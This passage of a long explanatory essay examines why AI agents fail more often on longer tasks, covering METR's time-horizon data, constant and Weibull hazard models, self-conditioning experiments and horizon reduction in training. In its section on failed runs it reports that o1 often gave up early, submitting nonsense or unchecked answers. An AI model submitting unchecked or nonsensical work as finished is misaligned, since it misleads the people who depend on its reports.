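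At fivefold growth each year, transcripts double in length about every five months. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Rein's best guess, made with very low confidence, was a doubling every four months since 2024. If the human length of training tasks has grown as fast as the transcripts, longer training tasks could account for most of the rise in horizons. The comparison is rough, because a model can also produce a longer transcript by reasoning more about a task of the same length.

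### Whether agents handle rare episodes worse

Some skills are useful only in long episodes. An agent can write a simple script in one go, but to get the best result from an eight-hour machine-learning experiment it has to divide its remaining time and computing power between competing ideas. The METR researcher reports that models often misjudge how long their work takes and persist with failing approaches. A commenter on the same post suggests that training episodes still fit within a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. If so, training does little to teach the model to keep notes for work that won't fit.

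Long episodes also fill a model's context with its own earlier output. Such a context is unfamiliar because, as the METR researcher points out, pretraining didn't include long stretches of model-written text, at least for earlier models. It also contains more of the model's own errors, which make further errors more likely through self-conditioning. But the researcher suspects that simple versions of this explanation are wrong and that only a more sophisticated one might matter.

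The main dispute is about how much training on long tasks an agent needs. A commenter on Ngo's post thinks that training mostly on short tasks, then a little on longer ones, will teach an agent to do long tasks well. The commenter estimates that AGI will need around 10²⁹ calculations, and says Cotra and others put it at around 10³⁶, ten million times higher, because they expect a model to need a great deal of training on long tasks. Zhao and colleagues' small models learned an unseen kind of problem from a tiny share of new examples, which favours the commenter's view, though those problems were far simpler than a week of software engineering.

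METR's results support the same side, if the guesses about training are right. The early Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, and the METR researcher thinks models probably trained mostly on far shorter tasks. If this one did, it completes about half of the tasks that are several doublings longer than those it usually trained on. Its performance could still decline with each doubling, but only gently. If Anthropic instead trained it on many 16-hour tasks, its horizon would show little about how it handles episodes that were rare in its training.

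### Splitting long tasks into familiar parts

A long task might also be just a series of short, familiar ones. Ngo accepts that people can almost always break down work that takes more than a year, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, into subtasks that don't require the full context. If that is true of a seven-year proof, it may well be true of a month's work on a payment system.

Suppose that a different engineer takes over such a project every hour, reads the last one's notes, and leaves notes for the next. If the engineers can finish the project this way without wasting too much time on handovers, nobody has to work on it for longer than an hour at a stretch. This arrangement could suit an agent even better, because language models read long written records much faster than people do. A task that takes one person a month might then resemble many one-hour tasks from the agent's training.

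METR responds by choosing tasks that are harder to divide, such as the debugging job in which each repair exposes a new fault. An engineer who took over that job halfway through would need to know almost everything the others had tried.

This requirement excludes tasks made of independent parts, but the parts can still be familiar. METR's *Desiderata*, a guide for designing its evaluation tasks, allows designers to combine several smaller tasks into a harder one. It discourages only contrived links, such as a first task that yields a password for the instructions to the second. As with the nine website upgrades, an agent might have practised every step of such a task but never the whole sequence. The debugging job therefore shows that long tasks can require more than a series of separate short ones, but it doesn't show how far that extra requirement is from training.

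METR's selection process also makes its tasks less typical of long work in general. METR prefers tasks that take at least six hours, ideally with unpublished solutions that are not especially close to anything in the training data. Rein, the METR researcher, suspects that avoiding tasks that split into parts has also led to long tasks that depend on specialised knowledge, such as cryptography. In one example he gives, the agent has to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for turning data into short codes. He says this task demands expertise more than a long series of actions. Many long office jobs divide much more easily, so length could be a weaker sign of distance from training there than in METR's set. However, Rein doubts that missing expertise explains the failures in METR's results, because models seem to know the relevant fields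 well.

### Short tasks that are harder than long ones

The argument also implies that an agent that fails at one length will generally do worse at greater lengths. Epoch AI found large exceptions when it examined why systems with horizons of about an hour had not automated more short tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people completed about 73% of the tasks and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read.

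Extra time can also make a task easier, because it can give an agent more chances to correct its mistakes, even if it makes more of them. An agent with a long programming job can run its tests, see what failed and try again, whereas an agent whose two-minute task is to send one irreversible payment can't retry.

A physicist commenting on Ngo's post objected that how hard a task is for a language model depends on what a person does in the time it takes. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, but the physicist expected language models to manage it soon. The physicist had spent a similar time, a month or two, working out how a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, would perform. Unlike the summary, that work resembled nothing on the internet, and it involved building up a set of new concepts until the trade-offs between them became obvious.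 The physicist doubted that language models would ever be able to do it.

Ngo agreed that AI systems won't master all one-month tasks at once, and claimed only that they will master them closer together than one would expect without his framework. He also replied that an expert with a month to write a good summary would explore new concepts too, so a passable summary doesn't match what a person could do in that time. He rescues the framework by raising the standard for the long task, but he also concedes the commenter's main point. If a month-long summary is difficult because it requires new concepts, then the difficulty comes from novelty, and the task's length is a rough sign of it.

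### A limited number of skills

Even if longer tasks lie further from training, the distance may not keep growing as tasks get longer. A commenter on METR's 2025 results argued that if an agent can do tasks below some length but not above it, it must lack a skill that becomes important around that length. People have a limited number of skills that AI systems lack, and most of them probably already matter for fairly short tasks. An hour's work may require many skills that a six-minute job doesn't, but a ten-day project requires few beyond those needed for a one-day project.

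Suppose that tasks of up to an hour draw on 100 skills, tasks of up to a day on 130, tasks of up to a month on 138, and tasks of any length on at most 140. An agent that trained on tasks of up to an hour and learned only the first 100 skills could lack 30 skills on a day-long task, 38 on a month-long one and 40 on a ten-year one. In working hours, these tasks are about 8, 170 and 20,000 times as long as the longest training tasks. Measured by length, the ten-year task is over 100 times as far from training as the month-long one, though it may require only two more skills that the agent lacks.

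The objection assumes that an agent either has a skill or lacks it. Another commenter replied that an agent may have every relevant skill at half the human level and improve gradually at all of them. This reply better fits the explanation given by Kwa and colleagues, who attribute most of the rise in horizons to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. These improvements also help with ten-minute tasks, so agents may have extended their horizons by improving skills they already had rather than by acquiring ones that only long tasks require.

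Long projects can also bring new situations without requiring new skills. A person who runs a company for ten years is much more likely to face a recession than one who runs it for a month, and an agent may have met few recessions in training even if it knows how to cut costs. Such rare events keep accumulating even after a project stops requiring new skills. But an agent can read about recessions in histories of the past two centuries, which gives it some familiarity with events that few managers have lived through.

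If the objection is right, horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because each further doubling of length would require fewer new skills. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates towards infinity. Rein thought that growth had probably moved to a faster exponential since 2024, but cautioned that 10 or 15 data points can hardly distinguish one curve from another. Growth also depends on how much developers spend on training, so even a clear acceleration wouldn't prove that agents were running out of skills to learn. The commenter became less confident in the general argument after the discussion, but still found it plausible that going from one hour to ten is harder than going from one year to ten.

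An agent that has learned nearly all the skills needed for a week's work could therefore find a month-long task only slightly less familiar than a week-long one. It might still fail the month-long task more often, because about four times as much work gives it more chances to make a fatal mistake.

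## How failure rises with task length

Agents do worse on longer tasks. Using METR's data, Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and plotted the averages against the logarithm of the task's length. A straight line fitted the results with an R² of about 0.8, so length accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in average success between tasks.

This figure is partly due to the wide range of task lengths, and METR's three sets of tasks differ in more than length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had average success rates of 100% on the single-step tasks, 58% on HCAST and 4% on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems. Any measure that put the three sets in that order would correlate well with success. Over a narrower range, length can be a much weaker guide to success, as Fithian found for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes.

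The link between task length and failure is also weaker in some kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes from its main analysis any benchmark on which success depended too weakly on length for a time horizon to be meaningful.

### Difficulties that models share

Tasks of the same length still differ a great deal in how hard they are for models. To measure this, Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success on a task departs from what the task's length predicts:

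excess success rate = (observed success − predicted success) / predicted success

If the curve predicts a 40% success rate, a model that succeeds 60% of the time has an excess success rate of 0.5, and one that succeeds 20% of the time has an excess success rate of −0.5.

Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between different models' excess success rates. These departures would be random, and so uncorrelated between models, if length were the only thing that made tasks hard. The correlation between raw success rates was 0.71, so length explains much of the similarity in which tasks are hard for different models, but a good deal of similarity remains after accounting for length.

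Every model may do poorly on the same task because it is unlike what they were trained on. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and on similar automatically graded exercises, so a task that is unlike one model's training is probably unlike the others' too. But every model's success rate would also be low for the task's length if the task were simply hard or its length had been underestimated.

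One of the real changes to METR's own code, writing simple comments in ten Python files, shows how much the measured length can matter. It took the people who maintained the code less than five minutes and an outside contractor about an hour and a half. Three models failed it in about 30 attempts. These failures seem to reveal a strange weakness shared by all three models if the task is counted as five minutes long, but models of that time would often have failed a 90-minute task anyway.

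Smaller errors in length are common. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempt times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Every model's results use the same measured lengths, so an error in a task's length shifts every model's excess success rate on that task in the same direction. These shared errors probably account for some of the 0.38.

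*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, estimates how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Its statistical model gives each task its own difficulty instead of assuming that equally long tasks are equally hard. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23, so a ten-minute task can be as hard for models as a typical task of nearly four hours.

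A statistician who works with METR replied that guessed task lengths inflate this spread. The statistician recalled that only about five of the 30 longest tasks have times from people who completed them. The reanalysis also treats the recorded lengths as exact, and its author expects a model that allowed for errors in them to show less spread.

But some changes between models are hard to attribute to measurement error. The current set has five RE-Bench tasks, all rated at eight hours. On four of them, success rates rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public, which include all five from RE-Bench, lowers the newer model's horizon from 12 hours to a little over seven.

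Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, which would otherwise be an obvious explanation. METR points out that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems in general, where the aim is to get the best possible score. Whether that comes from more practice at such problems or simply from greater ability, the kind of task mattered as well as its length.

### A constant chance of failure

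*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses a model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, to formalise the idea that longer tasks offer more chances to fail. The model's central quantity is the hazard, which here means the chance of a fatal failure per unit of task length, given that none has happened yet.

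In Ord's model the hazard is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom. The chance of success at task length t is then:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h acts as a half-life. An agent succeeds at half of tasks of length h, a quarter of those of length 2h and an eighth of those of length 3h. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

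Ord justifies the formula by arguing that a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them. If the subtasks are equally long and each carries the same independent risk, multiplying their chances of success gives the formula. The result is the same whether an hour's work is treated as one subtask or as six of ten minutes each. In this model, an agent that has completed nine hours of a ten-hour task is no more likely to fail in the last hour than it was in the first.

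Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. A constant hazard of about 1.2% per minute would give it that horizon. METR's logistic curve needs a second number to fix its slope, so suppose that the agent's 80% horizon is 12 minutes. That is close to the average slope for METR's models, which implies 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% ones. The two curves then predict:

| Task length | Success with a constant hazard | Success on the logistic curve |
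|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 87% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 16 hours | less than 0.01% | 8% |

With a constant hazard, the agent does better on short tasks and much worse on long ones. Its 50% horizon is always about 3.1 times its 80% horizon, because 2^(−t/h) equals 0.8 when t is 0.322 times h, the 50% horizon. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about four. Ord considered this close enough to 3.1, given the noise in the results, and judged that a constant hazard fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer parameter.

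However, the gap was four- to sixfold across the models that Kwa and colleagues tested. A ratio of four in one model's results could be an error, but the other models' ratios are off in the same direction.

### A hazard that falls with length

The Weibull curve, another standard tool of survival analysis, allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The shape parameter k controls how the hazard changes with task length. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls.

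The ratio between the two horizons is enough to estimate k, because (t/h)^k equals 0.322 at the 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, k is about 0.82, and if it is a sixth, k is about 0.63. The agent in the example, with horizons of 60 and 12 minutes, has a k of about 0.7, so its hazard halves with each tenfold increase in length. Under the Weibull curve, it would complete 16% of four-hour tasks and just under 1% of 16-hour tasks.

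METR's original results therefore already show a falling hazard. The logistic curve also implies one whenever its slope β is 1 or less, and GPT-5's slope is about 0.81.

Hamilton (2026) checked this by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data on each task, and found that k was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no lower than that of weaker models. This would explain why the 80% horizon has doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon (every 204 days versus 207, according to Kwa and colleagues). If k stays the same while the hazard falls, both horizons grow by the same factor.

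These results led Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The models' results are less independent than this suggests, because the models all attempted largely the same tasks. An odd selection of tasks would distort every estimate of k in the same way. But Hamilton found similar margins of error when he resampled whole tasks, so a few odd tasks probably aren't responsible.

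Errors in the listed task lengths can also make the hazard appear to fall faster than it does. If a task listed at eight hours really takes people three, agents will complete it more often than a true eight-hour task, which makes long tasks look easier than they are. Likewise, a task listed at ten minutes that really takes 40 will make short tasks look harder.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. For Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which would put k just below 0.5. METR then changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell to nine hours, although the model's record had only improved, and the 80% horizon rose to more than two hours. The ratio between them dropped from about 11 to less than 4.5, which corresponds to a k of at least 0.75. Much of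 the apparent fall in this model's hazard therefore came from failures on short tasks and is weak evidence of how the model performs on long ones.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum discussion of recent results, includes the suggestion that measurement noise explains why the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened for new models, after years in which the two moved together. METR's tests support this. When METR hid groups of related tasks and predicted the results from the rest, the most accurate curve used the same slope for all models. Giving each model its own slope added more noise than information. Ord met the same problem with Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. He expected a lower k and was puzzled when the fit gave an ordinary one, perhaps because there is so little data on any single model.

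Correcting for errors in task length would probably raise k, but not to 1 in every case. METR roughly estimates that a correction would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. For Opus 4.6, this would increase k from just below 0.5 to about 0.6. But METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain and cannot rule out any reduction in the 50% horizon from 0% to 60%.

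Hamilton's figure for people is even lower, at about 0.37. He suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models have a higher background rate of failure throughout. If so, people may be better at correcting their mistakes.

But METR's human data are a poor basis for this comparison. According to Kwa and colleagues, their payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Giving up early would look like a hazard that starts high and then falls. The human results also pool people of different abilities. Ord's first paper pointed out that the combined success rate of such a group falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, even if each person's hazard is constant.

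The exact shape of the curve is also unsettled. Hamilton compared Weibull and logistic curves for 14 models, and each curve fitted better for seven. METR's tests on hidden tasks also found little difference between them. In the example above, the two curves agree at 12 minutes and at one hour, but the logistic curve predicts about ten times as many successes at 16 hours. METR has very few tasks of that length to check this against. Ord estimates that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on the logistic curve.

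### What the curve shows about distance

The measured values of k are below 1, which looks like evidence that a long run does not take an agent steadily further from its training. If it did, each hour should be riskier than the last, and k would be above 1.

Some early results did seem to show a rising hazard. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's method, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks of one to two hours and none of those of two to four hours. An agent that reached the limits of its training after two hours might produce a drop like that. But the range from one to four hours contained only 14 tasks, and Kwa and colleagues report that the same model completed some tasks longer than four hours, which it shouldn't have done if length itself had stopped it at two. The two- to four-hour tasks were more likely an unlucky selection.

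A falling hazard is just as hard to interpret, because METR's success rates record only whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. Nobody has tracked an agent through a ten-hour task and measured a fall in its hazard. The curve compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones, and the risk of failure per hour may vary between them.

Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper that if some tasks are easier per hour than others, the hazard for the whole set will fall with length even if it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks at every length have a hazard of 2 per hour and the other half 0.2 per hour. (A hazard can be above 1 because it is a rate, not a probability.) The chance of completing a task with hazard λ and length t is e^(−λt). At two hours, that is about 2% for the hard tasks and 67% for the easy ones.

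At the start, the average hazard is 1.1 per hour. After two hours, nearly all the attempts that haven't failed are on easy tasks, so the average hazard among them is only about 0.25 per hour, even though no task's hazard has fallen.

The same effect can hide a rising hazard. Suppose the agent moves away from its training during each run, so the two hazards rise steadily over the two hours, one from 2 to 3 and the other from 0.2 to 0.3. The average still falls, from 1.1 to about 0.33. Therefore, k can be below 1 whether the agent's distance from its training grows, stays constant or is zero.

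There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third. If those tasks had all carried the same risk, each attempt would have had an even chance of success, and GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six attempts on only about one task in 64.

The LessWrong reanalysis suggests that such a mixture could greatly lower the 80% horizon. It gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than a minute on tasks picked at random, some of which are much harder than average. The 21-minute figure is about a third of METR's 50% horizon for the model, which is roughly what a constant hazard would give, but the match is only suggestive because the two horizons come from different statistical models. The statistician who works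 with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent systems that were about twice METR's own, so the drop may be far smaller than the reanalysis suggests.

Distance from training could even cause every failure while the hazard stays constant. Suppose one subtask in 50 requires something the agent never learned, and these subtasks are scattered at random. A task with 34 subtasks then has about a 50% chance of containing none of them (0.98^34 ≈ 0.50). Over many tasks, success would decline with length exactly as in Ord's formula. Later subtasks would be no further from training than early ones, and the agent would fail longer tasks more often only because they contain more subtasks.

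Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish a missing skill from random slips. An agent that lacks a necessary skill should fail every time, while one that makes occasional slips should sometimes succeed. GPT-5's results show both patterns, but consistent failure doesn't show whether the obstacle was unfamiliar or just too hard.

### Five explanations for failure on long tasks

A co-author of METR's time-horizon paper set out five possible explanations in 2026 for why models fail more often on longer tasks:

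1. Long tasks are less well defined and depend more on judgement or taste.
2. They require narrow expertise that the model may not have.
3. They involve more steps, so a random failure is more likely to occur somewhere along the way.
4. They take the model into situations unlike its training, or fill its context with its own errors and so lead to more of them.
5. They require the model to manage its time and resources.

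Random failure is the only explanation that doesn't require the task to differ from training, because an agent can slip on steps it knows thoroughly. The researcher thinks this is definitely part of the explanation, but points out that a simple version can't explain why the same model has different time horizons in different fields. If the risk of failure depended only on the length of the work, a model would be no more likely to fail during an hour of legal work than during an hour of programming.

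Unfamiliar situations are a matter of distance by definition, and this is the explanation most directly tied to distance that grows during a run.

A lack of expertise is also a kind of distance, but it concerns a task's subject and can stop an agent in the first ten minutes. It would make failure rise with task length only if longer tasks required rarer knowledge. Like Rein, the researcher doubts that this explains the results on METR's tasks, but thinks it could be a large part of why models can't complete big projects on their own.

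Judgement and taste involve distance less directly. A 15-minute script is easy to specify and test, but a month-long project may require an engineer to work out what a client wants and to write code that other people can maintain. A program can't easily grade either of these, so models may have had little feedback on such choices in training. METR scores its tasks automatically, but the researcher notes that the longer ones leave more room for taste, for example in how to improve an experiment.

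Agents may also manage time poorly because they were trained on short episodes, which seldom require them to divide up a working day. But planning may simply be difficult, in which case agents could remain bad at it even after plenty of practice. The researcher thinks people often neglect this explanation.

The failed attempts are of limited help in choosing between these explanations. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1. In 16, the model abandoned the task too early, submitting either nonsense or an answer it hadn't checked. Seven failed through faulty reasoning, six through poor planning or a poor choice of tools, and only two because the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. GPT-4, an older model, failed for that last reason in 12 of 31 runs.

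Agents had evidently become better at recovering from mistakes, though o1's failures were on harder tasks. An agent could stop too early because of bad time management, a random slip, or a habit learned in short training episodes where a quick answer was usually good enough. The record of a failed run would look much the same in all three cases.

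## Experiments that change only the length

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in many ways besides length, but an experimenter who builds their own tasks can add steps while keeping the rules, information and required skills the same.

In Ord's constant-hazard model, the chance of error is the same at every step, so an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 37% of 100-step tasks and 13% of 200-step tasks. But if longer tasks take the agent further from its training, its error rate per step should rise. If its accuracy drops to 98% in the second hundred steps, it completes only about 5% of the 200-step tasks. Completion rates fall in both cases, so an experiment has to measure the accuracy of single steps to distinguish them.

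### Execution with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires neither planning nor outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If "alone" is 46 and "doubt" is −64, the totals are 46 and then −18. The model only has to carry out a given plan, because the dictionary contains all the knowledge it needs and the words it receives determine which numbers to add.

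Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share of turns in which the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that reports 47 for the first word and −17 after the second has made only one mistake. If the model made mistakes at a constant rate per turn, task accuracy would fall while turn accuracy stayed level.

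Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would be enough to produce that result, but accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on.

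Models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so neither operation was the problem on its own. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

For a model whose accuracy per step stays at p, Sinha and colleagues derive the number of steps it can complete half the time:

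H = ln 0.5 / ln p

The horizon H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 at 99.9%. A model can therefore extend its horizon tenfold by making fewer mistakes on steps it already knows, without generalising any further from its training.

### Long contexts and earlier errors

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because the context fills with the model's mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. Any further decline when they added errors at the same length was self-conditioning.

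They found both effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. So greater size had largely solved the problem of context length but not that of self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models do this because pretraining teaches them to continue a text in the most likely way, and a page of sums with many mistakes probably has more mistakes further down. On this explanation, the model's own errors create a situation where a pattern it learned well does harm, as in the project with the misread date field.

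Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, behaved differently. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding rather than for continuing its context plausibly. It may also be because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn.

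The second explanation has some support, because models without reasoning also improved when only their most recent turns stayed in the context. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, but their earlier reasoning remained in the context, so this result is consistent with both explanations.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could sum with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and other very large models failed on lists of more than six words.

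Reasoning models still do worse on longer tasks when the material is harder. The benchmark *R-Horizon* chains problems so that later ones depend on earlier answers, and even the most advanced reasoning models in its tests did significantly worse on the chains. The models also divided their reasoning poorly between the problems. But a chain score could fall only because errors compound, so it is weaker evidence of distance than a fall in turn accuracy.

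The adding task is also far simpler than most agents' work. It offers no choice of actions, and task accuracy gives no credit for correcting a mistake. To check whether self-conditioning matters elsewhere, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was correct.

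### Beyond a known training length

Sinha and colleagues used finished models whose training they did not control, so they could not tell when a run became longer than those in training. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to imitate correct actions in four-step workflows and then testing it on longer ones. In one test, the model worked alone. In another, it received the correct earlier steps each time, so its mistakes could not affect the next step.

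| Steps in the workflow | Length ratio | Workflows completed alone | Accuracy after step four, given correct earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 100% | none to measure |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 68.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 0% | 50.4% |

The drop in accuracy per step is large enough to account for the failures in the last column. Four more steps at 68.8% would leave a 22% chance of success, close to the 25% that the model achieved. Compounding can't explain the failures, because the model made no errors on four-step workflows and at a fixed error rate would have made none on longer ones. Self-conditioning can't explain them either, since the earlier steps were correct.

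The later steps were not much harder in themselves either. Before this training, the model chose the right action 42.5% of the time in four-step workflows and 35.9% in 16-step ones, again with correct earlier steps. Training on the longer workflows also changed the result, which suggests the model had failed at them because they were unfamiliar.

This is the clearest sign among these experiments that longer tasks can be further from training. However, as a workflow gets longer, more output from earlier steps accumulates in the model's input, and *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* does not separate the effect of that output from the effect of the number of steps.

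An agent trained on longer tasks can also do worse on short ones. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on recorded runs of different lengths. On one short text-editing task, the agent trained at a length setting of 8K succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 rounds on average. The agent trained at 16K succeeded in three and took 23 rounds. On another short task, the 16K agent often produced a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting flaw. Eight attempts per task are too few to establish the size of the effect, but by the length ratio, both tasks would be well within the range covered by training.

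### Why longer puzzles destabilise training

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how task length affects training itself. They built tasks that require the same decision rules and kind of reasoning but different numbers of actions. The tasks included Sudoku, where more empty cells mean more moves, and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way so that one car can leave. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a third-party listing, their main model was again Qwen3-1.7B.

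In these experiments, greater length alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable. Part of the problem is exploration. A model that picks the right move 80% of the time completes a ten-move puzzle in about 11% of attempts and a 30-move puzzle in about 0.1%, so at the longer length it has almost no successful attempts to learn from.

The other part is credit assignment, or working out which moves deserve credit or blame. If a model makes 49 correct moves and then a fatal one, a single penalty at the end counts against all 50. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the resulting training signal grows in proportion to the number of actions, so a 50-move puzzle would have ten times the variance of a five-move puzzle.

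Zheng and colleagues compared the usual methods with one that should avoid this growth. Their method makes a random change to all the model's parameters, lets the changed model attempt the whole puzzle, and moves the parameters towards the changes that scored well. On Sudoku puzzles with five or ten empty cells, the two approaches performed similarly. With 15 empty cells, their method was 12.5 percentage points ahead, or about four puzzles in a test set of 32. The margin is small and they were testing their own method, but the advantage appeared at the length where their theory predicted it.

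Kim and colleagues took another approach, which they call horizon reduction: lowering the number of decisions a model makes before its next reward. A model can combine several moves into one action, so filling 30 cells three at a time takes ten decisions. Alternatively, a trainer can set intermediate goals, such as completing one 3×3 box of the Sudoku. According to the lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, both methods made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, Rush Hour and web navigation. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* also points to length as the main obstacle in a different setting, where agents learn from fixed datasets. Many standard methods in that setting stopped improving well short of the best possible performance, even with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data.

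This gives developers another reason to train mostly on short tasks, as Ngo's argument assumes they do, but it doesn't show that an agent trained that way will fail at long ones.

### Longer puzzles at test time

Kim and colleagues found that models trained with horizon reduction did better on longer versions of the same tasks, which they had not seen in training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a third-party summary of the study, describes a model trained on Sudokus with 20 to 30 empty cells that could still solve some with 45. The summary attributes this to higher accuracy on each step.

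A puzzle with 45 empty cells is only 1.5 times as long as one with 30. If a model solves 90% of the shorter puzzles and its accuracy per cell stays the same, it should solve about 85% of the longer ones. Good results at this length are therefore expected if per-cell errors simply compound.

Sudoku also makes the transfer easier. The current board contains everything needed for the next move, so the model doesn't have to remember how it got there. After 15 correct moves, a 45-cell puzzle has become a 30-cell puzzle like those in training, so only the first 15 moves take place on unfamiliar boards. In the workflows of *State Representation*, by contrast, the early steps resemble training and the later ones add more and more unfamiliar material. This difference may explain why the Sudoku model kept its accuracy on longer tasks and the other model lost it.

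WisPaper adds that the Sudoku models, although they had generalised across lengths, did not transfer to puzzles that required a new solving technique.

*h1* (2025) shows that training on short tasks can be useful even without such transfer. It joins short problems into chains and gradually lengthens the chains during training. Its mathematical analysis treats accuracy at each position in the chain separately, and assumes that training on shorter chains can't change accuracy at later positions. Short chains still help, because a model that gets the early problems right more often has more chances to earn a reward for the next one. Under these assumptions, starting with short chains requires exponentially fewer examples than training only at full length. A successful curriculum therefore doesn't prove that a model can handle lengths it has never practised.

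### How short trips can prepare an agent for long ones

In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) work out conditions under which training on short tasks is enough. They study agents that must reach a given goal, such as a position on a map. An agent has horizon generalisation if choosing the best actions for all nearby goals guarantees that it also chooses the best actions for all distant ones.

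Planning invariance makes this possible. An agent is planning invariant if it takes the same action when given a distant goal as when given a suitable waypoint on the route. For example, a person who crosses a bridge to reach a station sets off in the same direction whether told to go to the station or to the bridge. Breaking the trip into stages doesn't help such an agent.

The argument from planning invariance to horizon generalisation has four steps, given here in simplified form:

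1. The agent acts optimally on every trip shorter than some distance c, from every starting point.
2. For a goal less than 2c away, choose a waypoint about halfway along the shortest route. Both halves of the trip are shorter than c.
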